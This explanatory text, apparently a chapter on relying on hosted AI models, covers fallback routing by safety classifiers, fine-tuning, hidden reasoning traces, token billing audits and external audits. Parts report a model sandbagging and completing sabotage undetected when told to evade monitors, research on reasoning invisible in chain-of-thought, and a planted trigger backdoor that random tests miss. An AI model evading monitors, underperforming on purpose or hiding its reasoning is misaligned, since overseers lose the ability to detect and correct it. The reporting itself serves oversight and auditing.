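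When Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added composite numbers to the test, accuracy still fell between versions, from 84% to 51%. Performance on that task did change, but much less than the first figures suggested. Critics of the code test are right that it did not show a loss of coding ability. But the failures were real for a customer whose software ran each reply without cleaning it up, though a one-line fix would have removed them. A test for drift should therefore score format and content separately.

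### DeepSeek's plan for V4 Pro

On September 10, 2026, DeepSeek (2026) announced that it was phasing out V4 Pro, its largest model. From September 14, it would send all requests for deepseek-v4-pro to the smaller V4.1 Flash, at the lower Flash price, until it released a V4.1 Pro. It gave no date for that release, and customers had four days to test V4.1 Flash before the switch.

DeepSeek argued that V4.1 Flash was better, faster and cheaper. Its benchmarks mostly supported this for programming, but not for knowledge. Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026) compares the two:

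| | V4 Pro | V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (programming) | 62.7 | 74.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 87.9 | 90.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 92.4 | 90.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools (expert questions) | 42.7 | 36.8 |
| Peak price per million input tokens | $1.32 | $0.30 |
| Peak price per million output tokens | $3.96 | $1.20 |

The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) collected objections from developers. One had validated a workflow on V4 Pro and didn't want to start testing V4.1 Flash on live customers. Another, who ran education software, had to repeat a content safety review after every model change because each model follows safety instructions differently. Neither claimed that Flash was worse. When a provider routes a retired model's name to another model, customers don't get the error message that would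 have alerted them to the change.

DeepSeek cancelled the plan before it took effect. It now keeps V4 Pro available at the old price "in response to user demand", but hasn't promised for how long. The customers who complained kept their model, though nobody cited a contractual right to it. DeepSeek did not keep the older V4 Flash, and requests for it go to V4.1 Flash.

### When a safety filter hands over the request

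A provider can also change the model for a single request. For example, when Claude Fable 5's safety classifiers decline a request, an older Claude model can answer it. Fable 5 is better than the older models at tasks that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Anthropic says it chose Claude Opus 5 for biology requests because it can't give a malicious user as much help.

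In Anthropic's own apps, this switch is on by default, and the user sees a notice. API customers have to turn it on, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Otherwise, they get a refusal. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a web page the customer has never seen can trigger the switch.

Suppose the shop has set Claude Opus 4.8 as its fallback, and a complaint describes how a customer broke into the shop's website. Claude Fable 5's classifier flags it as a cybersecurity request, and the API runs the same request on Opus 4.8. The shop gets one reply, which reports the handover in three places, as Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes:

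| Part of the reply | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Model name | Claude Opus 4.8, the model that answered |
| Fallback marker in the content | The model that declined, the model that took over, and the category "cyber" |
| List of attempts in the usage record | One entry for Fable 5 and one for Opus 4.8, with the tokens for each |

The classifier can also trigger partway through an answer. If the shop receives answers piece by piece, Opus 4.8 continues from the text Fable 5 has already written, so the finished answer contains text from both models. If the shop receives answers whole, the API discards Fable 5's text and Opus 4.8 starts the answer again.

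For about an hour after a switch, the API sends later turns in the same conversation straight to the fallback model. Those replies carry no marker because no model declined the requests. A shop that looked only for the marker would count them as Fable 5's work. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) advise developers to read the list of attempts instead. They also warn that each request needs its own fallback setting, which may be missing from requests built separately by a retry button.

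The arrangement has changed while the model's name has stayed the same:

| | At launch, June 2026 | By September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Named reasons for a refusal | Cybersecurity, biology, extraction of reasoning | Also development of competing AI models and general harms |
| Fallback for biology | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Charge for a biology request refused before any output | None | Normal rate |
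| Sign of such a refusal within a streamed reply | None | A marker at the start |

Anthropic updated the biology classifier on its own platform on August 6, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. In the meantime, two customers could send the same question to the same snapshot through different hosts and get answers from different models. Anthropic is also working on classifiers for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 that factor in how much it trusts an account, so two customers of the same host might get different treatment. As Blake (2026) points out in *Anthropic Opus 5.5 Cuts Price but Silently Reroutes Agents*, the promise of a fixed snapshot covers the weights but not the classifiers and routers around them.

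### What developers objected to

When Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September 2026, the technology site The New Stack ran the headline "Your agent calls might secretly get routed to an older model." In *Routing to older models is the part that should make everyone nervous*, claudenews (2026) imagined trying to debug an agent that had suddenly got worse, and asked Anthropic to always name the model that answered.

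Anthropic's API already does this, and it switches models only for customers who have asked for it, so "secretly" is too strong for someone who calls the API directly. The word fits better for people using another company's software, who can't see the switch if that software turns on the fallback and passes along only the text. Blake describes a related problem for companies whose contracts specify which model may handle which data. If their logs record only the requested model, the logs will be wrong for every request that fell back.

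The sharpest criticism of Claude Fable 5 concerned a limit on the model's help with AI development, which Anthropic had disclosed only in a 319-page document, according to Fortune (2026). Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called the cybersecurity and biology filters frustrating but accepted Anthropic's right to use them, because users are told when a filter is triggered.

Rerouting also makes it hard to measure how good the model is. The testing company Vals AI scored Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond. With the older Opus 4.8 answering the questions that Fable 5 declined, the score was 93.18%, the second best. It was 55.56%, in 94th place, when refusals counted as failures. The difference of 37.62 points came from Opus 4.8's correct answers, which made up about two in five of those credited to Fable 5.

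A customer with the fallback turned on will get something like the higher score, and a customer without it something like the lower one. Neither measures how much science Fable 5 knows. Its score on just the questions it answered wouldn't either, because the classifier doesn't pick questions at random. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over, but those tasks may have been harder.

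Test results therefore need to state the fallback setting. Anthropic notes that it measured one of its published scores for Opus 5.5 without a fallback and counted interventions by the safeguards as failures. It adds that customers would get better results in practice. Inspect, a free evaluation program from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lets testers name up to three fallback models, or name none and record the refusals.

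### Rerouting to save money

Some companies reroute requests to cut costs. The coding company Cursor sells a router that assigns each query to a model according to the query's context, complexity and field. Early users saved 30% to 50%, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026). If the router chose between two models, one costing a quarter as much as the other, and all queries were equally long, those savings would mean that the cheaper model handled 40% to 67% of the queries.

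A customer who buys a router has agreed to let it choose the model, and may well be happy with the result. Problems arise when routing is a default setting. Lawyers cited in the same report say that contracts usually treat AI models as a service, so warranty rules for goods are hard to apply and the wording of the contract matters more. A customer who needs a particular model should get a clause that names the snapshot, requires notice before it changes, and specifies whether the provider may substitute another.

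### Fine-tuning a model without seeing its weights

The shop can adapt a hosted model to its own categories by fine-tuning it on past examples. It might collect 1,000 old complaints, each labeled with the category its staff chose, and keep 200 back for testing. It uploads the other 800 as a file of requests and desired replies, names the snapshot it wants to train, and chooses a few settings, such as how many times the training goes through the file.

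The provider's computers then run the model on each example and adjust its weights to reduce a number called the loss:

loss = −Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x* is the complaint and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the tokens of the desired reply. If the model gives a probability of 20% to "delivery" for a complaint that belongs there, the loss is 1.61. If training raises the probability to 90%, the loss falls to 0.11. When training ends, the provider gives the shop the name of an endpoint that only the shop's account can use.

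The provider may train all the model's weights or only a small addition to them. LoRA, a common method, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds the product of two narrow tables to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the narrow tables might be 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, so the provider trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The choice of method affects what the model can learn, but the customer usually doesn't make it.

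| The customer sees | The customer doesn't see |
|---|---|
| The examples it uploaded | The weights, before or after training |
| The settings that the provider offers | The rest of the training recipe |
| The loss during training | Which weights changed, and by how much |
| The private model's answers | What else the model learned or forgot, except by testing |
| The price | What the provider does with the examples, beyond its stated policy |

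A falling loss can be misleading, because a model can memorize examples without learning anything general. *FineTuneBench*, by Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), tested this with the fine-tuning services that OpenAI and Google then sold. The researchers trained five models on new facts, such as recent news and invented people, and then asked about them in different ways. On average, the models answered 37% of these questions correctly. When the training was meant to replace something they already knew, such as an old medical guideline, they answered 19% correctly. GPT-4o mini did best, and the two Gemini 1.5 models learned almost nothing.

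These results are two years old, and the models they concern have long had successors. The researchers couldn't tell whether Gemini was bad at learning facts or Google's hidden training method changed the model too little. A customer with a disappointing private model still can't tell which is the cause.

More recent work shows that ordinary fine-tuning can change a model a great deal. Kim and Kang (2026) designed *AlienLM* to let people use hosted models without the provider being able to read the text. They used a secret list to swap nearly all the tokens in the vocabulary for others, so that "Hello World" became "Dear crazy" followed by punctuation. They then fine-tuned models on examples in this scrambled language. Across four open models, the fine-tuned versions kept 82% to 87% of the original average score on seven benchmarks.

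Results varied widely around the average. Llama 3 8B fell from 67.3% to 46.6% on MMLU, while the larger of two Qwen models rose from 72.9% to 80.7% on school mathematics. A customer who had tested only mathematics would have thought the training did no harm. Kim and Kang also cite earlier research in which fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training even though the examples looked harmless. They put the cost of such training through a commercial API at a few hundred dollars.

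Providers have offered fewer models for fine-tuning than for ordinary use. In 2024, OpenAI let customers tune GPT-4o and Google let them tune Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Anthropic's customers could tune only Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model of its generation, and only through Amazon Bedrock. A company that plans to fine-tune has to check whether the provider allows it for the snapshot the company wants, and what happens to the tuned model when the provider retires that snapshot.

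### Methods that need probabilities

Other ways of adapting a model change its output and not its weights, but they need the logits or log-probabilities. One is calibration, which adjusts the model's probabilities so that, for example, answers given a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. The shop might want to send doubtful complaints to a person, which works only if the probabilities reflect how likely the model is to be right.

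Suppose the model has logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "billing", "delivery" and "other". It gives "billing" a probability of 66.5%, but only half of the past complaints given that probability were about billing. Dividing the logits by 2 lowers the probability to 50.6%. The shop can find the best divisor from its labeled complaints and do the division on its own computer, without the API's temperature setting. Log-probabilities work as well as logits here, but the shop needs them for all three categories.

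Proxy tuning goes further. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, fine-tune a small open model and apply the change in its logits to a large one:

**z**ₙₑw = **z**ₗₐᵣgₑ + (**z**ₜᵤₙₑd − **z**ₛₘₐₗₗ)

Take the courier's three delivery days again. A small model trained on the courier's records has learned that parcels often come on Friday:

| | Monday | Tuesday | Friday |
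|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Small model before tuning | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Small model after tuning | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Large model's original probability | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| New probability | 21.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |

Liu and colleagues used small Llama 2 models as proxies to close 88% of the gap between the 70-billion-parameter model and its own fine-tuned version. But the method needs the large model's logits for every token it writes. OpenAI's interface can return up to 20 log-probabilities per token, so a customer could only reorder those 20 candidates and would have to send a new request for each token. Anthropic's interface returns none, so the method doesn't work there.

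When there are only a few possible answers, the customer can estimate the missing probabilities by repeated sampling. Estimating one probability to within three percentage points took about 950 requests in the parcel example, which might be acceptable for a single important decision but not for every complaint. The customer can also ask the model how confident it is and calibrate that number against past results, though the stated number may have little to do with the model's internal probabilities.

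### What retirement destroys, and what open weights cost

A fine-tuned model consists of a base model and the changes made to it. The customer of a fine-tuning API can't download either, and the changes would be useless without the base model's weights. When the provider retires the base model, the customer keeps its examples and test results but has to pay to train again on another model. Its prompts and calibration may not suit the new model.

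Open weights avoid this problem. Had DeepSeek removed V4 Pro from its own API as planned, anyone could still have run the published weights or bought access from another host. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, lists both the September and October versions of that model for download. On DeepSeek's API, the name deepseek-flash refers only to the latest version.

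The disadvantage is cost. V4.1 Flash takes up about 510 gigabytes. Yotta Labs, which rents out hardware and so has an interest in the question, considers eight large graphics chips (GPUs) the practical minimum for running it. It estimates that V4 Pro needs about 1,600 gigabytes, more than eight 141-gigabyte GPUs can hold. The table assumes 10,000 complaints a day, each with 1,000 input and 200 output tokens, and a rent of $3 per GPU per hour.

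| Choice | Cost per day | Who decides when the weights change |
|---|---|---|
| V4.1 Flash from DeepSeek, off-peak | $2.70 | DeepSeek |
| V4 Pro from DeepSeek, off-peak | $10.56 | DeepSeek |
| V4 Pro from Yotta Labs | $15.84 | Yotta Labs |
| A 7-billion-parameter model on one GPU | $72 | The shop |
| V4.1 Flash on eight GPUs | $576 | The shop |
| V4 Pro on sixteen GPUs | $1,152 | The shop |

At these prices, the shop would have to process about 2.1 million complaints a day before running V4.1 Flash itself became cheaper than using DeepSeek's API. That assumes eight GPUs could handle the load and leaves out the cost of staff to maintain them. Buying V4 Pro from another host costs far less, but the shop then has to trust that host not to quantize or replace the model.

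For a narrow task such as sorting complaints, the small model may be the best option that gives the shop control. Kim and Kang trained a model of that size in about 12 hours on four GPUs, which would cost $144 at the assumed rent. The shop would own the model and could run it unchanged for as long as it liked. The shop would give up the abilities of the strongest closed models, which matters little for sorting complaints but would matter a lot for a programming assistant.

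### A regression test for the complaint sorter

A regression test checks whether something that used to work still does. Suppose the shop stays with Claude Fable 5. For its test, the shop picks 200 past complaints whose correct category its staff agree on, including some that a safety filter might flag, such as one about a leaking bottle of weedkiller. It keeps the complaints, instructions and settings the same in every run. In each run, it sends every complaint five times, which produces 1,000 answers.

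Before relying on the test, the shop does four runs to see how much the score varies when, as far as it knows, nothing has changed. A complaint that the model sorts correctly with probability *p* adds 5*p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of the score. The results might look like this:

| Complaints | Number | Correct each time | Expected correct answers | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 160 | 100% | 800 | 0 |
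| Slightly ambiguous | 30 | 80% | 120 | 24 |
| Hard | 10 | 30% | 15 | 10.5 |
| Total | 200 | | 935 | 34.5 |

One run has a variance of 34.5, so its standard deviation is 5.9 answers. The average of the four baseline runs has a quarter of that variance, or 8.6. The difference between a new run and the baseline therefore has a standard deviation of √(34.5 + 8.6), or 6.6 answers. The shop sets its alarm at a fall of 20 answers, about three standard deviations.

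| True fall in accuracy | Chance that one run raises the alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 1 percentage point | 6% |
| 2 percentage points | 50% |
| 3 percentage points | 94% |

With one run a week, the chance of a false alarm within a year is about 6%. A threshold of 11 answers would catch smaller changes, but it would also raise two or three false alarms a year, and staff would soon start to ignore them. If a tenth of the shop's requests went to a model 20 points worse, the score would fall by two points, and the chance of an alarm within four weeks would be about 90%.

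The total may stay the same if the model starts to file refund requests under "delivery" but gets better at the hard complaints. The shop therefore also checks each complaint that the model categorized correctly in all 20 baseline answers, and investigates if at least four of the five new answers are wrong. It counts replies that its software can't read separately from wrong categories, so that an added polite sentence doesn't look like a loss of ability. It also counts refusals and answers from a fallback model separately.

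A run costs $20 at Claude Fable 5's price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, if the requests are as long as those in the cost comparison. When the alarm goes off, the shop repeats the run, then checks whether its own software has changed and which model names appear in the replies. If it still has no explanation, it can try another host or use the statistical tests for a substituted model. Before a planned change, the shop can also run the same 200 complaints once on each candidate successor to find out which sorts them best, while the old model is still available for comparison.

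## Hidden reasoning, hidden instructions and the bill

When the shop's regression test raises an alarm, its staff will want to know why the model chose the wrong category. The obvious place to look is the reasoning that most current models write out before they answer, but the shop can't read that text, even though it pays for every token of it.

### From question to answer

Suppose a customer writes, "You charged me twice for a parcel that never came." The model first writes a reasoning trace, perhaps a few hundred tokens long, in which it compares "billing" with "delivery" and checks the shop's instructions. It then writes the answer, which depends on both the trace and the complaint.

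The provider removes the trace from the reply, but the shop can usually ask for a summary instead. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company uses a different model to write the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives that summary.

If the conversation continues, the model may need its earlier reasoning. The provider can store that reasoning or send it to the shop in an encrypted block. The shop can't read the block, but its program has to keep it and return it unchanged with the next message. The provider's server then decrypts the block and puts the original reasoning back into the prompt.

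Customers used to see more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning and the Claude 4 models only a summary, as AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) records. Since Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic has left out even the summary unless the customer asks for it. The three large developers now have similar policies:

| | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | Google, Gemini 3 |
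|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | Never returned | Never returned | Not returned |
| Summary | On request; the customer may have to verify its organization first | On request | On request, but may be empty |
| Encrypted reasoning | Returned if OpenAI doesn't store the conversation | Returned with each block of reasoning | Returned with each block of reasoning |
| Turning reasoning off | Not possible | Not possible | Depends on the model; some have a "minimal" level |
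| If the customer edits an earlier message | The API drops the reasoning that followed | The API may return an error | The customer must resend the reasoning blocks unchanged |

The last column comes mostly from Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers Gemini 3 and older models, so Gemini 4 may differ.

Customers don't always get the summary either. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, JD42 reported that one type of OpenAI summary had begun to come back empty. A Gemini 3 Pro Preview user wrote in *Missing Gemini thought summaries* that summaries had suddenly stopped for requests that used to return them, though they still arrived when the answer was sent piece by piece.

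### What the customer loses

If the model files the double charge under "delivery", it may have misread the complaint, or the shop's instructions may contradict each other. The trace might show which. Without it, the shop has to guess the cause, change the instructions and run the test again.

The loss matters more with an agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps using tools. If the shop lets an agent pay refunds, the trace might show, before any money leaves the account, that the agent has misunderstood the refund limit. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) objects that hiding the trace lets a faulty process run longer before anyone notices.

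Anthropic offers a partial substitute in several of its models, which can write short progress updates between tool calls, and the customer can ask to see summaries of them. But the models may skip any update, and Anthropic says they write fewer in long chains of tool calls, which are the hardest to supervise.

OpenAI monitors the reasoning traces when its own staff use GPT-6 Astra, and it runs a parallel system on customers' requests that involve tools. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in the trace and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages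 in ordinary-looking text.

The admission is credible because it doesn't make the company look good, but outsiders can't measure the size of the change. According to the same overview, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. If the flagging system relied on the traces, some of that drop could have come from Astra revealing less in them, and outsiders can't check this without seeing the traces.

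### The providers' reasons and the critics' reply

The main reason providers give for hiding reasoning traces is to prevent distillation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* adds that a trace can reveal information the model left out of its answer. A model might work through part of a cyberattack before refusing to help with it. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* also presents protecting exact traces as a matter of cyber safety.

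Skipping the summary also lets Claude customers start receiving the visible answer sooner. That is a good reason to make the summary optional, but not to withhold the trace from customers who want it.

O’Shei replies that customers pay for these tokens and need them to trace errors. Hiding them may also give less protection against copying than it seems to. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that data easily obtained from current APIs can improve a copy's reasoning as much as the full traces would. But O’Shei says OpenAI's own comparison found that exact traces worked better than summaries. It is therefore unclear how much hiding the traces slows copying, and honest customers can't use them either.

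### Would the full trace explain the answer?

A customer who reads a summary has to trust that it matches the trace, and that the trace reflects what produced the answer.

Only the provider can check the first of these. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but customers have nothing to compare them with. In one of OpenAI's sample replies, the model is asked for the capital of France and answers in one short sentence, but the reasoning summary is a whole paragraph, much of it about whether to add a hint of the city's charm. A reader can't tell whether the model considered this at length or the summarizer expanded a passing remark.

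The second would be uncertain even with the full trace. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 leading models on three artificial reasoning tasks, with and without meaningless filler tokens. Many of the models did better with the filler, by up to 13 percentage points. Each extra token gives a model another round of computation, and the models evidently used the extra computation to work on the problem, although someone reading the output would have seen only the filler.

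With filler tokens, Claude Opus 4.5 could also satisfy a hidden arithmetic rule without becoming less accurate at its main task. This suggests a model could pursue a second goal without leaving any sign of it in the trace. The tasks were artificial, though, and the benefit depended on the model and the filler. When Baherwani and colleagues tried to train this ability into a model, the benefit didn't last.

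Traces also contain material that has little to do with the answer. In *CoIn*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) built an automatic check for whether a block of reasoning was relevant to the answer that followed. In tests on reasoning from the open model DeepSeek-R1, it rejected about 12% of the genuine blocks. They then showed the text of rejected blocks to a language model, which judged 36.7% of them irrelevant. By that estimate, about 4% of all the genuine blocks were irrelevant.

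Traces are still useful for supervision. If a trace shows the refund agent planning to exceed its limit, the shop has good reason to stop it. But a trace with nothing suspicious in it is much weaker evidence that the agent is behaving properly.

### Hidden instructions

The system prompt can also explain a strange answer, and customers often can't see all of it either. Anthropic began publishing the system prompts for its Claude apps in August 2024. xAI published its chatbot Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after an unauthorized change made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

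These publications are of limited use to API customers. Anthropic's published prompts apply to its apps, not its API. A shop that uses a model through a reseller or another company's software would need to see any instructions that company adds.

Such additions can greatly affect a model's scores. In the early trial by Wu and colleagues, Claude scored much higher without an instruction about refusing. A hidden prompt can also cost money. If a host adds 500 tokens to each request and bills for them at $10 per million, a shop that processes 10,000 complaints a day pays $50 a day for instructions it cannot see. The shop may notice the extra tokens in the input count.

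### A bill the customer can't check

Hidden reasoning is harder to check and usually costs more. The price of a request is

price = *ak* + *b*(*m* + *n*)

where *k* is the number of input tokens, *m* the number of reasoning tokens and *n* the number of tokens in the visible answer. The prices per token, *a* and *b*, are public. The shop can recount *n* but has to take *m* on trust.

Suppose the shop asks Claude Fable 5 to draft a reply to a difficult complaint. The draft has 300 tokens, and the bill includes another 4,000 for reasoning. At $50 per million output tokens, the output costs 21.5 cents, of which the reasoning makes up 20. If the provider had used 4,000 tokens but reported 5,000, the shop would receive exactly the same draft:

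| | Correct count | Inflated count |
|---|---|---|
| Visible answer | 300 tokens, $0.015 | 300 tokens, $0.015 |
| Reasoning | 4,000 tokens, $0.200 | 5,000 tokens, $0.250 |
| Total for output | $0.215 | $0.265 |

With 10,000 such drafts a day, the difference would be $500 a day. The proportions are realistic. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) shows a real request for which an OpenAI model used 2,624 reasoning tokens and 326 answer tokens.

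Customers cannot work out the number of billed tokens from the summary, because Anthropic and Google both charge for the full reasoning. Anthropic's newer models also keep earlier reasoning in the conversation, and the company bills it again as input. At $10 per million tokens, those 4,000 tokens would add four cents to each later turn, before any caching discount.

A customer can pay for reasoning and get no answer. If the shop caps the output at 300 tokens to save money, an OpenAI model may use all 300 on reasoning and stop. OpenAI recommends leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens at first.

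The shop can roughly check the token count against the response time. A model that writes 100 tokens per second needs 40 seconds to write 4,000, so a reply after five seconds would be suspicious. But the shop doesn't know the model's real speed, and several copies may have worked at once. OpenAI's "pro" mode, for example, bills for the total work behind an answer. The shop could also compare the count with what similar requests usually need. That might reveal a sudden jump across thousands of requests, but not a false count on a single one, because OpenAI's models use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

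### Auditing the count

Sun and colleagues propose that an independent auditor check the count without reading the trace. The provider first turns each reasoning token into a fingerprint, a list of numbers that represents the token and the block of text around it. It then hashes each fingerprint, which produces a short code that changes if the fingerprint changes. It combines these hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one code is left. Giving this code to the auditor commits the provider to the whole list of fingerprints.

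With four tokens, the first level has the hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄, the second has *h*₁₂ and *h*₃₄, and the third has the final code. To check the third token, the auditor asks the provider for that token's fingerprint, *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. The auditor computes *h*₃ from the fingerprint, combines it with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, and combines that with *h*₁₂ to get the final code, which must match the one the provider gave. For 4,000 tokens, each check takes only 12 additional hashes. A provider that reported 5,000 tokens but had fingerprints for only 4,000 would fail when the auditor asked for one of the missing 1,000.

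The provider could get around this by padding the trace with junk, so the auditor also tests whether sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. It starts with 30% of the blocks and checks more if the results are suspicious.

This caught up to 94.7% of padded traces on average when the provider had added three fake tokens for every real one. When only 10% of the tokens were fake, it caught 40.1%. Sun and colleagues argue that a provider has less to gain from such small amounts. That is true of a single request, but the gains can add up across a large account. They mention one test of OpenAI's o3 model that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772, so an extra 10% would have added almost $6,700.

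The larger obstacle is that the scheme needs the provider's cooperation. The provider computes the fingerprints, and after a false alarm it would have to show the original reasoning to clear itself. When Sun and colleagues tried to rebuild blocks of reasoning from the samples, they recovered much of the meaning but little of the wording. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that approximate traces are probably enough for someone copying the model, so a provider might refuse to cooperate. Even a perfect audit would not detect unnecessarily long reasoning, because the model really does generate those tokens.

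### Changing what the customer pays for

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) examines the incentive for providers to overreport tokens. It covers visible text, where a provider can raise the count without changing the words, because the same word can be split into tokens in several ways. A model might write "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", while the provider reports four: "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". A dishonest provider could advertise a lower price per token than its competitors and make up the difference by overreporting.

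The customer could object that the model would hardly ever split the word like that. Artola Velasco and colleagues therefore studied how much a provider could overcharge if it had to publish the probabilities and report only plausible splits. They proved that finding the most profitable plausible split is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it quickly in every case. But a simple shortcut worked on open models. For a small Llama model, it raised the count by up to 11.2% under the loosest definition of "plausible" and by 0.28% under the strictest. These gains came at a temperature of 1.3, which makes unusual splits more likely, and the shortcut was profitable only at temperatures above 1.

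Their remedy is to charge by the character. Suppose a token has four characters on average and costs $50 per million. The equivalent price is $12.50 per million characters:

| Reported split of "Damascus" | Price by token | Price by character |
|---|---|---|
| Dam, ascus | $0.0001 | $0.0001 |
| Da, ma, s, cus | $0.0002 | $0.0001 |

The provider then gains nothing by reporting more tokens. Its profit would vary from text to text, because its costs still depend on the number of tokens, but it could set a price that kept its average margin the same.

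Neither paper found a provider that inflated its bills. Sun and colleagues created the padded traces themselves, and Artola Velasco and colleagues simulated the dishonest provider. They show that overcharging would be profitable and hard to detect, which is a reason to want audits but not evidence that any provider overcharges.

Charging by the character wouldn't solve the shop's problem with the 4,000 reasoning tokens, because the shop can't count hidden characters either. A provider could charge only for the visible answer, at a higher price, and the shop could then check the whole output bill. But the provider would earn more by cutting the reasoning short, and the shop couldn't tell if it did.

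## What an audit through the API can and cannot establish

Auditors who work through an API see no more than a customer does, but that has sometimes been enough to expose a serious fault. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classified faces in photographs as male or female. None of the companies disclosed what data it had trained on.

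Existing sets of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru made their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin type. The researchers then ran the photographs through all three services in April and May 2017 and counted the wrong answers:

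| Service | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the faces and at least 61% of each service's errors. Poor photographs from some countries could have caused this, so Buolamwini and Gebru also analyzed the South African portraits alone, which were good and covered a wide range of skin types. The pattern was the same, and all of Microsoft's errors on those portraits were on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru couldn't tell from outside whether skin color itself caused the errors or whether the training data lacked certain facial features and ways of presenting gender.

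Within seven months, all three companies had responded with updates, and the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, according to Raji and Buolamwini's *Actionable Auditing* (2019). Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. Amazon's system still misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%.

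The contrast suggests that public criticism led to the improvement, but nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos earlier, so they may have been improving too. The second audit also used the same set of faces as the first, which anyone could download by then. A company could have tuned its service to those faces without improving it as much on other faces.

The audit worked because each photograph had one right answer, which the auditors knew in advance. The services did a single job, and a classifier of this kind normally gives the same photograph the same label every time. Someone auditing a language model for dangerous advice has none of these advantages. The range of possible requests is endless, experts may disagree about which answers are dangerous, and the provider may change the model or its filters before the audit ends.

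### What a clean result rules out

Buolamwini and Gebru only had to show that failures existed. Showing that a model has no failures is much harder, because any further request might produce one.

If a model fails on a share *p* of requests, the chance that *n* random tests all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An auditor who has seen no failures can ask how high *p* could be before such a clean run became unlikely, say less than 5%:

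(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Microsoft's service made no errors on about 385 lighter-skinned men. If those men had been a random sample of all lighter-skinned men, the true error rate could still have been as high as 0.8%.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures this would allow in a million requests |
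|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The shop receives 10,000 complaints a day, so 3,000 tests without a failure would not rule out ten failures a day. The shop could accept that if a failure meant putting a complaint in the wrong pile, but not if it meant sending out a customer's address. Three million tests of the same length would cost about $60,000 at Claude Fable 5's price, and somebody would have to judge three million answers.

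The rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the requests the model will get in use. Outside auditors don't have a provider's traffic, so they write requests that seem realistic to them or use public collections of conversations.

Random tests can miss failures that an attacker can trigger deliberately. Suppose someone tampers with a model's training so that it misbehaves whenever a prompt contains four particular words in a row. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible sequences. Three million random tests would almost certainly miss the right one, but the person who planted it could cause the misbehavior with one request. Auditors therefore search for failures as an attacker would. Finding a failure proves that it exists, but how much an unsuccessful search shows depends on how well they searched, and no formula turns that into a failure rate.

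### The case for looking inside

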